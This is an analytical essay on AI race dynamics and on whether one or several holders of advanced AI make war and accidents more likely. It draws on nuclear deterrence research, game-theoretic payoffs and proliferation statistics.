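A single holder could also lose control of its own AI. To beat every other military and AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The same power would make a failure of control catastrophic for the state that built it.

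Even a system that stayed under control would concentrate power at home. Whoever directed it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country and could more easily carry out a coup. This is a stronger objection to an AI monopoly than it was to the atomic monopoly. A president with atomic bombs still needs soldiers and officials to govern, and they can refuse illegal orders. AI could do much of their work. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, but they doubt that a hurried, secret project would produce one. Having several holders would not solve this, since each could still concentrate power within its own borders.

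Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. These are their illustrative payoffs, with state A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper's table, read with the row player first, has the 0s and 2s swapped. That would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races, so the payoffs here follow the paper's text. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Restraint is then worth 10*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Restraint is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even quite poor verification would be enough to make restraint the better choice.

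But a payoff of 0 for holding back alone is oddly mild, since the argument assumes that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If that payoff is −100 and the others stay the same, A needs to be 93% sure that B will hold back too. If the payoff when both race is −90, the figure falls to 56%. The trust required depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than for both to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, and they accept that the United States would then build. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

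In other models, too, states show restraint only under certain conditions. In a RAND model, incentives favour faster development until states design ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that under some conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. Sarah Kreps, in a paper collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues instead that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

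### Would the lead be decisive, and would rivals see it coming?

Leads of a few months, like those of late 2026, do not look decisive. To turn such a lead into military dominance, a state would have to find enemy submarines or build defences against their missiles before its rivals caught up. Both take hardware as well as software. The United States had a four-year lead in atomic weapons and spent most of it with too few bombs to win a war.

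*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that this would change once AI does most AI research. The state with the best AI would then improve it fastest, so its lead could only grow. That is plausible, but the lead could also shrink, because a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once and a shortage of chips could slow the leader.

States may also disagree about what they are racing for. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts people who see AI as winner-take-all with those who see an ordinary technological competition. A government in the second group would have little reason to attack the leader. Katzke and Futerman would answer that there is then no need to race such a government. But a state might race now because it expects its rival to adopt the winner-take-all view in two years.

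Visibility matters in Katzke and Futerman's argument because rivals must see a project to attack it and treaty partners must see one to trust each other. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what the models inside can do. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder. Rivals would probably see that a project was under way but not how close it was to success, so they would have reason to fear it and too little information to ease that fear.

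The best available evidence on how those who fall behind would behave comes from simulation games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on 43 sessions of a scenario exercise held over four years and found that races were destabilising. Katzke and Futerman note that players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. But players don't suffer the consequences of a war, so the games probably overstate how readily governments would start one.

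### National projects, mergers and joint projects

Having one holder could mean several different arrangements, which end different rivalries.

| Arrangement | Rivalry it would end | Rivalry it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A national project that outruns all others | None until it has won | Between states |
| A merger of companies in one country | Between those companies | Between states |
| A joint international project | Between its members' separate projects | With states outside, and among members over who controls it |

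Supporters of a national project argue that an American lead is better than a Chinese one and that restraint would give the lead away. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the view of AEI, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good objection to stopping alone, but it does not apply to a verified agreement to stop together. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make a milder proposal in *The Compute Coalition*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. They want democracies to cooperate on AI infrastructure and see "a narrow window to pull ahead". Even with a lead, this coalition would not have a monopoly, since China would keep its own developers. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish keeping a general technological advantage from racing to superintelligence.

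Any American national project would need the AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on nondefence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Washington could direct the leading companies or merge their frontier work. OpenAI set a voluntary precedent of sorts in its 2018 charter, where it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

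A merger of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's frontier work would end the commercial race among them, but Chinese developers and downloaded models would remain. Beijing might also find one state-backed project more alarming than three companies competing for customers. Putting the work in one place would make it easier to guard and, as Katzke and Futerman warn, easier to destroy in a single attack. The merger would also end the competition that now limits how much power any one company has.

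A joint international project, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium proposed in 2023, comes closest to what Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. Its members would face the same problem Baruch did in agreeing on which steps come first. The United States would be giving up a lead and would want inspections first, while China would be opening its laboratories to a rival that still had better models. Leaving would also be easier than under an atomic agreement. Baruch estimated that a state that seized an international atomic plant might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. A state that copied a joint project's weights could run the model the same day, so spreading the facilities among members would protect them much less than it would have protected them under the atomic plan.

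AI's private ownership, commercial value and low visibility would also make a deal harder than in 1946. But Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from the Baruch Plan's failure that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took that more modest approach.

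Some joint projects would increase the number of holders. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries outside the two leading AI states, to protect their sovereignty and give them more say in how the world governs AI. It cites Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents. A successful bridge-power project would be more like Airbus, which gave Boeing a competitor, than CERN, which pooled research that no member could easily afford alone. It would leave the world with three leading holders instead of two.

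### What smaller states could expect

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects the superpowers to race if nobody agrees on limits, with one of three results for states that cannot compete. If one superpower wins, these states keep only as much independence as it allows. If a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader, they face a major-power war that they had little chance of preventing. If a developer loses control of its AI, their people suffer extinction or permanent disempowerment along with the rest of humanity.

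Countries other than the superpowers have some means of pressure, but according to the study these are weak. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold equipment or chips, but the superpowers could build their own supply chains within a few years. Smaller nuclear powers could threaten to retaliate against dangerous AI development, but they would struggle to specify what would trigger retaliation, and the threat would be all or nothing.

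The remaining option is to side with a superpower and hope it wins, which the study calls the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. Suppose a government gives its patron a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, and gives each of the other three conditions an 80% chance if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 26%.

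The study assumes that AI will bring overwhelming military power. If progress levels off before then, aligning with a superpower looks more like an ordinary trade. Chatham House describes a strategy of committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that such a guarantee may be worth little. Still, while there are two superpowers, each has a reason to offer good terms, because a dissatisfied ally can threaten to switch to the other. A single holder would not have that reason.

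## Does each additional holder make war more or less likely?

One way to judge the danger of more holders is to count the pairs that could go to war with each other. *n* holders form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two holders, three for three, and 36 for the nine states that now have nuclear weapons. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of holders because each new holder forms a pair with every existing one, so a third holder adds two pairs and a tenth adds nine.

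Suppose that each pair of holders has a 0.1% chance of going to war in any year, whatever the other pairs do. With two holders, the yearly risk of a war is 0.1%. With nine holders, there are 36 pairs, so the yearly risk is 1 − 0.999^36, or about 3.5%, and the risk over twenty years is about 51%. If this reasoning is right, every new holder makes war more likely, and later arrivals add more risk than early ones.

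### Which pairs are dangerous

The calculation treats all 36 pairs as equally likely to fight, so it gives Britain and France the same chance of war as India and Pakistan. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, score military disputes between pairs of states from 1954 to 2010 by hostility and severity. The worst score in their data is 7. A pair-year is one pair observed for one year.

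| Pairs | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One state has them | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have them | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan alone | 1 | 21 | 3.54 |

There are 44 armed pairs rather than 36 because South Africa had weapons for part of the period. Twenty-five of them had no recorded conflict. Five pairs account for more than four-fifths of the conflict among nuclear states: India and Pakistan, the United States and China, the United States and Russia, the United States and Pakistan, and Russia and China.

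Only one conflict in those years usually counts as a war between two nuclear states: the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir, which killed more than 1,000 people. One war in 1,115 pair-years is a rate of 0.09% a year, close to the 0.1% in the example. But India and Pakistan had one war in 21 years, or about 5% a year, while the other 43 pairs had none in 1,094 pair-years. The average rate is therefore far too low for India and Pakistan and probably too high for nearly all the other pairs.

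The risk a new holder adds therefore depends mostly on whom it might fight. If Sweden had built the bomb it once worked on, it would have formed a pair with every existing nuclear state, but only the pair with the Soviet Union would have looked dangerous.

The example also assumes that one pair's war has no effect on the others. Alliances make that unlikely. In the extreme case, where any war would draw in all nine states at once, the yearly risk would be 0.1% instead of 3.5%, but the war would be far worse.

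The count also leaves out what the same states would have done without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought in 1947, 1965 and 1971, before either had tested a bomb. If getting the weapons made them less likely to fight, the number of nuclear-armed pairs could rise while the risk of war fell. The main question in the debate between the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan is whether the spread of nuclear weapons does lower that risk.

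### Why new nuclear states might be careful

Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons had made their owners cautious. He acknowledged that most people thought more nuclear states meant more danger, but said they were listing things that could happen without showing how likely they were. He thought the past was a better guide.

His explanation starts with what leaders expect from a war. Before nuclear weapons, they could hope to win and expect to survive if they lost. Britain and France entered the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory, with little information and vague plans. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping for a run of good luck and then a compromise peace. Leaders facing a nuclear opponent can see that such a gamble is a bad idea once they know that some warheads would reach their cities. They don't need a close estimate of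 the opponent's strength, because it matters little whether two warheads would get through or ten.

A nuclear state can still make small gains by force, but large gains threaten the victim's survival and so make retaliation more believable. Waltz also thought that a state defending its own territory would usually care more about the outcome than a state trying to take it. The attacker knows this, so it has another reason to hold back.

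Nuclear deterrence is also unusually robust to technological change. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete. A new missile doesn't make an enemy's old missiles obsolete, because missiles don't fight each other. A state can still destroy a city with weapons that are twenty years behind.

For a small nuclear force to deter, Waltz wrote, it must meet three requirements:

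- Some of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
- Its survival must not depend on firing early, when the alarm might be false.
- Nobody must be able to fire it by accident or without authority.

He expected poor countries to manage all this. Warheads are small enough to hide and move, and a state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess that it had more. An attacker would have to find every one. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised it could destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest, and the missiles that might survive were a good reason not to attack.

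Waltz's optimism had conditions that people who quote it sometimes omit. He was writing about nuclear weapons spreading slowly. He counted seven nuclear states in the first 35 years and thought it would be surprising if that number doubled in the 1980s. He also relied on the difficulty of building a bomb to keep out the least stable governments, which seldom sustain an expensive programme that takes years to produce results. And he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stay so far ahead that newcomers would not disturb the balance between them.

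He allowed that nuclear weapons might be used, but thought that if weak states used them, the superpowers would probably stay out and the world would survive. His conclusion depends heavily on this prediction, and there is no case to test it on. Anyone who expects a regional nuclear war to spread should want the chance of one to be much lower before welcoming new nuclear states.

### Why organisations might fail

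In *More Will Be Worse*, a revised version of a 1994 article, Sagan agrees that a nuclear war would be against any state's interests. But he doubts that states reliably act on their interests, because large organisations carry out their decisions. These organisations work by routine and tend to take the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. Their members notice what they have been trained to notice, and can become attached to a narrow measure of success and lose sight of its purpose. Departments also compete with one another, so a decision that suits one branch of the armed forces may be bad for the country.

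In Sagan's account, everyone involved can be intelligent and sane, unlike in the older worry that a new nuclear state might have a mad or stupid leader. He applies this account to the same requirements of deterrence and adds another, that a state must not attack a rival still building its first weapons.

He gives five reasons to think military officers find such preventive wars more attractive than civilians do. Their choice of career and later training incline them to "better now than later" thinking about war. They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy, with less attention to diplomatic or moral consequences. They prefer offensive operations, which let them follow their own plans. They plan one step at a time, so they think little about what follows a war. They also regard managing the peace as the politicians' job.

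American history offers some support for Sagan's claim that military officers are biased toward preventive war. Some air force generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, but their civilian superiors never gave the order. Some civilians held such views too. Waltz cites a speech by Truman's navy secretary, Francis Matthews, that appeared to favour a preventive war. He also argues that soldiers can be more cautious than civilians, since generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. The bias Sagan describes seems real, but it is dangerous mainly where nobody can overrule the officers.

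Sagan worries about new nuclear states because many of those seeking weapons when he wrote had military governments, or civilian ones too weak to control the army. An army that spends its time on coups and internal politics becomes worse at its ordinary work, including looking after weapons. Sagan treats the United States as a hard test for his theory because its forces are highly professional and under firm civilian control. He reasons that if they have had serious problems, other countries' forces will have worse ones.

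Nuclear warning systems have had serious problems. In November 1979 American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the radars and found nothing. The incident can support either side of the debate over whether more holders make war more likely. The routine failed, but other parts of the organisation caught the mistake. A country with fewer sensors, and with enemy missiles only minutes away, would have had less chance to catch it.

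Sagan compares the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to crossing thin ice once, which does not show that the ice is safe. He would rather see the United States and Russia copy some of the newer nuclear states, which kept a few weapons in pieces, stored them away from the missiles and put civilians in charge of the warheads. This arrangement makes accidents less likely but gives an attacker more time to destroy the weapons before anyone can assemble them.

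### What the formal models can prove

In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) modeled mathematically how the spread of nuclear weapons affects the chance that a conflict becomes nuclear. They assumed that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, but that a conflict between two nuclear states is unlikely to, because both fear retaliation. In their model, the chance of a conflict becoming nuclear first rises as more states get weapons, then falls to zero when every state has them.

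Counting mixed pairs, in which only one state is armed, shows why. If *n* of *N* states have nuclear weapons, there are *n*(*N* − *n*) mixed pairs. The United Nations has 193 members, so nine nuclear states make 1,656 mixed pairs, and a tenth would raise the total to 1,830. The number would not start to fall until about 97 states were armed. For the world as a whole, a model often cited in favour of nuclear spread therefore implies that each of the next several dozen nuclear states would make war more likely.

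The model gives more support to spread within a single rivalry. If one of two enemies has the bomb, arming the other removes the only mixed pair. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker therefore recommended letting nuclear weapons spread only to states that faced a nuclear-armed enemy. But a newly armed state would also form mixed pairs with all its unarmed neighbours, so the recommendation works only if the state has no quarrel with them.

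The result also holds only if the risk of nuclear war between two nuclear states is zero or very close to it. If all 193 states were armed, they would form 18,528 pairs. If each pair had an independent one-in-100,000 risk of nuclear war per year, the overall chance of nuclear war would be 17% per year.

Intriligator and Brito had taken up the same question a year earlier in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981). In *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), they warned against expecting much from such models. Suppose each of *n* nuclear states has a small probability *p* of deliberately starting a nuclear war in a given year. The total risk is then roughly *np*. When a tenth state joins nine others, the total falls only if *p* drops by more than 10%. Showing that the risk falls therefore requires knowing how much more careful each state becomes, and few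 models in economics or political science can provide that estimate.

Brito and Intriligator thought that accidents and other unintended behaviour would probably matter more than deliberate war. Fear of retaliation does little to prevent a technician's mistake. If every holder has the same fixed risk of an accident, the total risk rises almost in proportion to the number of holders. This is slower than the growth in the number of pairs of holders, but no amount of mutual deterrence reverses the increase.

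### What the record shows

No state has used nuclear weapons since a second one acquired them in August 1949, but this is only weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next 77 years would have been 46%. At 3.5% a year, it would have been about 6%. The record makes very high yearly risks unlikely, but it is consistent with a yearly risk of either one in a hundred or one in a million.

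Researchers have therefore looked at lesser conflicts, of which there are many more. In *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, Asal and Beardsley (2007) compared the severity of violence in crises with the number of nuclear states involved, using data from the International Crisis Behavior project. Crises with nuclear participants were more likely to end without violence, and war became less likely as the number of nuclear participants rose. The pattern remained after they controlled for other factors, including the participants' non-nuclear strength.

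This is the most direct statistical support for the view that more holders mean more restraint, but it concerns the number of nuclear states in a crisis, which can stay at two while the number in the world rises from five to nine. It also includes only crises that have already happened. Asal and Beardsley caution that their results do not show that adding nuclear states to a crisis can prevent war, and do not cover the other risks of nuclear spread.

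*Nuclear weapons as shields*, a later paper by Beardsley and Asal (2009), partly addresses the problem of starting from crises. It covers all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and allows for two ways in which the selection of cases could mislead. Opponents of nuclear states still showed restraint in using violence. But nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, and states with weapons programmes were more prone to crises. The period when a state is trying to become a holder may be more dangerous than the period after it succeeds.

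Other research compares pairs of states. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons and much less likely when both did. Pairs of nuclear states also took more risks in minor disputes. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. If neither side expects a fight to become nuclear, both may feel safer starting a small one.

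*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) reports that earlier work implied two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. No data set could show an effect that large. If ordinary rivals fought once in a hundred years, researchers would have to observe nuclear rivals for 270 million pair-years to expect a single war, and the historical record contains little more than a thousand.

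Bell and Miller (2013) repeated the 2009 analysis in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing* and traced the figure to a computational error. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and were neither more nor less belligerent in minor disputes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. Bell and Miller attribute this to states taking on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons.

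Their reanalysis removes the evidence for a huge effect but does not rule out a smaller one. With only one war among 44 armed pairs, even a fairly large reduction in the risk of war could fail to reach statistical significance.

The results also depend on which pairs of states are compared. In Bailo and Goldsmith's figures, nuclear-armed pairs have an average conflict score 25 times as high as unarmed pairs. Nuclear weapons may not be the cause, because most unarmed pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have little to fight about. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, makes a similar objection to the claim that nuclear states start more disputes. That finding relied on pooling every pair of states in one regression. When Suh allowed for differences between pairs, that result became much less reliable, but nuclear states were consistently less likely to be the targets of military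 disputes.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better comparison with a method called synthetic control. For a pair such as India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs into a weighted mixture that resembled the real pair before it became nuclear. They then compared the real pair's later record with that of the mixture, which stands in for an India and Pakistan that never got the bomb. They had enough data for three pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three showed the rise in conventional conflict that the stability-instability paradox predicts.

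Some of the disagreement may come from what studies count as conflict. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. For example, during the Cold War the Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the United States, and the United States armed Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union. A study that counted only direct clashes would miss much of the superpowers' fighting.

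Given these studies, it is fairly likely that enemies treat a nuclear state with more care and that some of the hostility moves into indirect conflict. The studies do not establish how much nuclear weapons reduce the chance of war. They also cannot isolate the effect of the total number of holders, because there is only one world to observe and the number rose slowly while much else changed.

### Nuclear spread in simulations

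Researchers can use a simulation to run the same world several times with different numbers of nuclear states, which is impossible with real history. In 1963 the political scientist Richard Brody published the results of one such simulation, in which people played the leaders of imaginary countries. The countries began in two blocs, each led by a nuclear power. Partway through, other countries acquired nuclear weapons. The blocs then became less cohesive, and players saw less threat from the opposing bloc and more from within their own.

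The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran seven-player games in 2004 and 2005 to study missile defence in a world with more nuclear powers. It concluded that defences helped keep such a world stable. Heritage had long supported missile defence, so its conclusion warrants some caution.

Such exercises are useful for finding consequences nobody had thought of. In Brody's game, for example, a new weapon loosened alliances, which nobody could have predicted by counting pairs. The exercises are a poor way to estimate how likely war is, because players risk nothing, know the game will end, and follow rules somebody else wrote.

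### Whether retaliation would work with AI

Counting pairs is even less reliable for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the result depends on whether one counts states or companies. The two states at the front form one pair, while the fourteen companies at or near the front form 91, though none of them has an army. A new laboratory in California would add fourteen pairs of companies but no country that could go to war.

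The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, which would still deter a major war between them if five more countries trained frontier models, unless AI made it possible to find and destroy the weapons before they could be used. The more immediate question is whether additional AI holders would increase the kinds of conflict that nuclear weapons do not deter, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and support for other people's wars. Atwell and Logan's findings suggest that rivals who are afraid to fight openly would use these methods.

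Most of Waltz's reasons for optimism don't apply to these smaller attacks. Nuclear deterrence works despite large errors because almost any retaliation would be a disaster. But a retaliatory cyberattack might black out a city or do nothing, and neither side can be sure which until someone tries it.

Unlike missiles, AI systems also have to fight each other, as battleships did. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software has to beat the model the defender uses to find and repair them. In the British and American test of software attacks, Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the best American models. A country that relied on the weaker model for retaliation could lose its deterrent the next time the enemy updated its software. Governments would again need accurate estimates of one another's strength, and Waltz thought that errors in such estimates caused wars.

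Some parts of a state's AI capability would survive an attack more easily than others. A government can keep copies of a model's weights in a dozen places, much as Waltz imagined a small state hiding its warheads, and an attacker would be unlikely to find them all. But data centres are much harder to hide, and after an attack on them a state might still have its model but no computers to run it on. It could prepare for this by renting computers abroad, if the countries that owned them were willing to take part in the retaliation.

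Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Waltz argued that no state would dare to fire a nuclear weapon anonymously, because it could not count on staying unidentified. Having few holders keeps the list of suspects short, but when many governments can run the same downloaded model, identifying the model used in an attack does little to identify the attacker.

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of gaining the attacker 10 units, and the attacker would lose 20 units if the victim retaliated. The expected gain is 5 units, so the attack is worthwhile unless the chance of retaliation is above 25%. If the victim has no evidence and picks at random among equally plausible suspects, the chance of hitting the real attacker is 33% with three suspects and 20% with five. In this example, deterrence works with three holders and fails with five. Real victims would have some evidence, such as motive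 and the attacker's methods, so the decline would be less regular. The example also leaves out suspects who are wrongly punished.

Waltz thought the risk of wrongful punishment would encourage caution, since a state like Libya would have to moderate even its rhetoric or others might blame it for someone else's attack. This risk may encourage less caution when holders are hard to identify, because a government that has quietly downloaded a model need not worry about its reputation as a holder.

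AI can also spread faster than nuclear weapons. Waltz's argument assumed that nuclear weapons would spread slowly enough for rivals to adjust to each new holder, and that building a bomb would take years of stable government. Even a government that may not last the year can download an AI model in hours.

Open-weight models might support the optimists' view because they can spread quickly. In Bueno de Mesquita and Riker's model, the danger comes from mixed pairs, in which only one state is armed, and it is greatest when about half of all states are armed. Nuclear weapons would take generations to spread past that point, but a widely downloaded AI model could in principle go from a few holders to nearly all states at once. This would reduce the danger only if having the AI model protected a state from attack. A government with the weights but few chips and engineers would remain an easy target,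 so many pairs would stay mixed in practice.

### Why accidents carry over

Sagan's argument depends on far fewer assumptions about AI than Waltz's does. An accident can happen in any organisation that operates something dangerous, whether or not anyone can see, trust or survive retaliation. Every AI holder is or contains such an organisation. AI companies have routines, competing departments and narrow measures of success, such as public test scores, that staff can come to treat as the goal.

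Some of his argument does not apply directly to AI companies, because they have no military officers trained to think about preventive war. That danger depends on how closely governments and armed forces become involved. If armed forces ran the leading AI projects, his five reasons would apply to them much as they applied to air force generals in the 1940s.

How fast the risk of accidents grows with the number of holders depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Three laboratories that train their own models have three separate chances of an accident, though each may learn from the others. A hundred governments that run copies of one open-weight model share its hidden flaws. A fault in the model could appear everywhere in the same week, so the hundredth copy might only slightly raise the chance of a failure but make it considerably larger. Each government would still make its own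 mistakes in using the model, and some would have removed any safeguards it came with.

Sagan advised keeping few nuclear weapons and storing them disassembled, far from the means of delivery. A government that wanted a model only for its armed forces could similarly keep the weights offline and away from the chips, but a company can't do this if its revenue depends on keeping the model available to hundreds of millions of customers.

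## Why might three holders be harder to stabilise than two?

A third holder adds two more pairs that could go to war. It can also change what happens between the first two, which counting pairs misses. It can join one of them, wait to attack whichever comes out of a fight weaker, or trick them into fighting. Deterrence among three major powers, each of which must account for both of the others, is called three-body deterrence. The name comes from astronomy, where the motion of two bodies that attract each other is easy to predict, but nobody has found a general solution for three.

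### The nuclear triangle in 2026

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, while China, France, Israel and Britain had a few hundred each at most. The superpowers could plan against each other and largely ignore everyone else. That began to change in the summer of 2021, when satellite images showed China building about 230 silos for long-range missiles at two desert sites.

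*Optimal Deterrence* (Acton 2025) cites Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 operational warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. The Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030. The United States had 3,748 warheads in 2023, counting those in storage. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, meaning those on missiles or assigned to bombers. China used to store its warheads apart from its missiles, but now keeps some mounted and on alert.

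China's nuclear arsenal is still much smaller than Russia's or the United States', but it is growing quickly, and no treaty has limited any of the three arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. In mid-2025 Russia was modernising its forces without enlarging them, though it had threatened to expand them if the United States built a national missile defence. Russia was also helping China with early-warning technology. An Atlantic Council analysis points out that American plans from the early 2010s assumed that China's arsenal was modest, Russia was not an acute threat and arms control was working, and that none of these assumptions now holds.

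### Why three powers cannot all have parity

Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, argued in *The New Nuclear Age* (2022) that a system of three great nuclear powers would be much less stable than one of two. He first noted that Washington and Moscow had sought parity from 1969 onwards, trying to keep their arsenals about the same size so that neither could feel inferior. With three powers, a cautious planner might want to match the combined arsenals of both rivals, in case they acted together.

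They cannot all do this. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the sizes of the three arsenals. Each state matches the other two combined only if

*a* ≥ *b* + *c*

*b* ≥ *a* + *c*

*c* ≥ *a* + *b*

Adding the three lines gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2(*a* + *b* + *c*). This is possible only if the total is zero, so all three conditions hold only when nobody has any weapons. If just two of the states have this aim, both can achieve it only if the third has no weapons, because the first two lines add up to 0 ≥ 2*c*. With only two powers, the conditions are *a* ≥ *b* and *b* ≥ *a*, which equal arsenals of any size satisfy.

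If three states each tried to match the combined arsenals of the other two, they would never finish. If each started with 1,550 weapons and in every round built up to the total the other two had held in the round before, each would have 3,100 after one round, 6,200 after two and 12,400 after three. Krepinevich calls this a Red Queen's arms race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is.

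Each state could instead settle for a fraction *r* of its rivals' combined total. The same addition shows that all three can achieve this only if *r* is at most one half, and at one half the three arsenals must be equal. Each state would then have to accept that the other two together have twice as many weapons as it does. The United States could call a larger force a precaution against both rivals, but Acton expects that China and Russia would each see it as an attempt at superiority over itself.

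### Whether a third power discourages a first strike

Krepinevich also worries about crisis stability. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of "the fear of being a poor second for not going first", which he compared to a gunfight between two people where the quicker draw wins. Missiles with several warheads make this fear worse, because one of them can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. China has developed a missile that can carry up to ten warheads.

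A third power can either reduce or increase the pressure to strike first out of fear of a surprise attack. Suppose A, B and C have 1,550 weapons each, and a surprise attack uses up 500 weapons and destroys 1,200. If A attacks B, A has 1,050 left and B has 350, but C still has 1,550. A would then be weaker than C, which is a good reason not to attack. Krepinevich considers this argument and rejects it because a leader in a crisis may not think peace is still possible. Such a leader may fear waiting more, since if B strikes A first, A is left with 350 weapons against B's 1,050 and C's 1,550.

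A third power therefore makes an unprovoked attack less attractive but makes being hit first more frightening. In this example, a leader who cared only about how many weapons remained would strike first if they thought B was more than 42% likely to attack. That is a high threshold, and the calculation leaves out retaliation by B, whose remaining 350 weapons could do terrible damage to A's cities. Krepinevich's argument is strongest for leaders who expect to be attacked anyway and worry about coercion afterwards. He adds that in China and Russia one man could decide with little need to consult anyone.

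### How many weapons have to survive

A country can deter a rival with a smaller arsenal than the rival's, as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. In 1964 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that 400 surviving weapons would be enough, because they could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Krepinevich argues that facing two rivals would double this to 800, because a country that fired its last 400 weapons at China would have none left to deter Russia. He thinks that ensuring 800 survived would arguably require starting with 3,100, which neither rival would tolerate.

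Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, describe a "third man in" problem, in which Russia might attack the United States believing that Washington would be afraid to use its remaining weapons while China was watching. They take the problem seriously but think the United States could solve it with the weapons it has. If it threatened to respond to an all-out attack by hitting cities with about 100 high-yield warheads, a force of 1,000 might be enough to guarantee that 100 survived.

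Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) similarly argue in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* that the danger from two nuclear peers is greatly exaggerated, and that a larger arsenal would not improve deterrence even in the most demanding scenarios. The Biden administration agreed, and its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in June 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined.

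To see how much the third power adds, suppose the United States has 1,550 weapons and each attack leaves the same share *s* of its remaining weapons usable. In the "third man in" case, Russia attacks, the United States fires back, and then China attacks what is left. If 100 weapons are enough to punish each rival, the United States needs *s*(1,550*s* − 100) ≥ 100, so *s* must be at least 29%. If China and Russia attack together, 1,550*s*² weapons survive and the United States needs 200 of them.

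| Weapons needed to punish each rival | One rival | Two rivals, one after the other | Two rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% must survive each attack | 29% | 36% |
| 400 | 26% | 65% | 72% |

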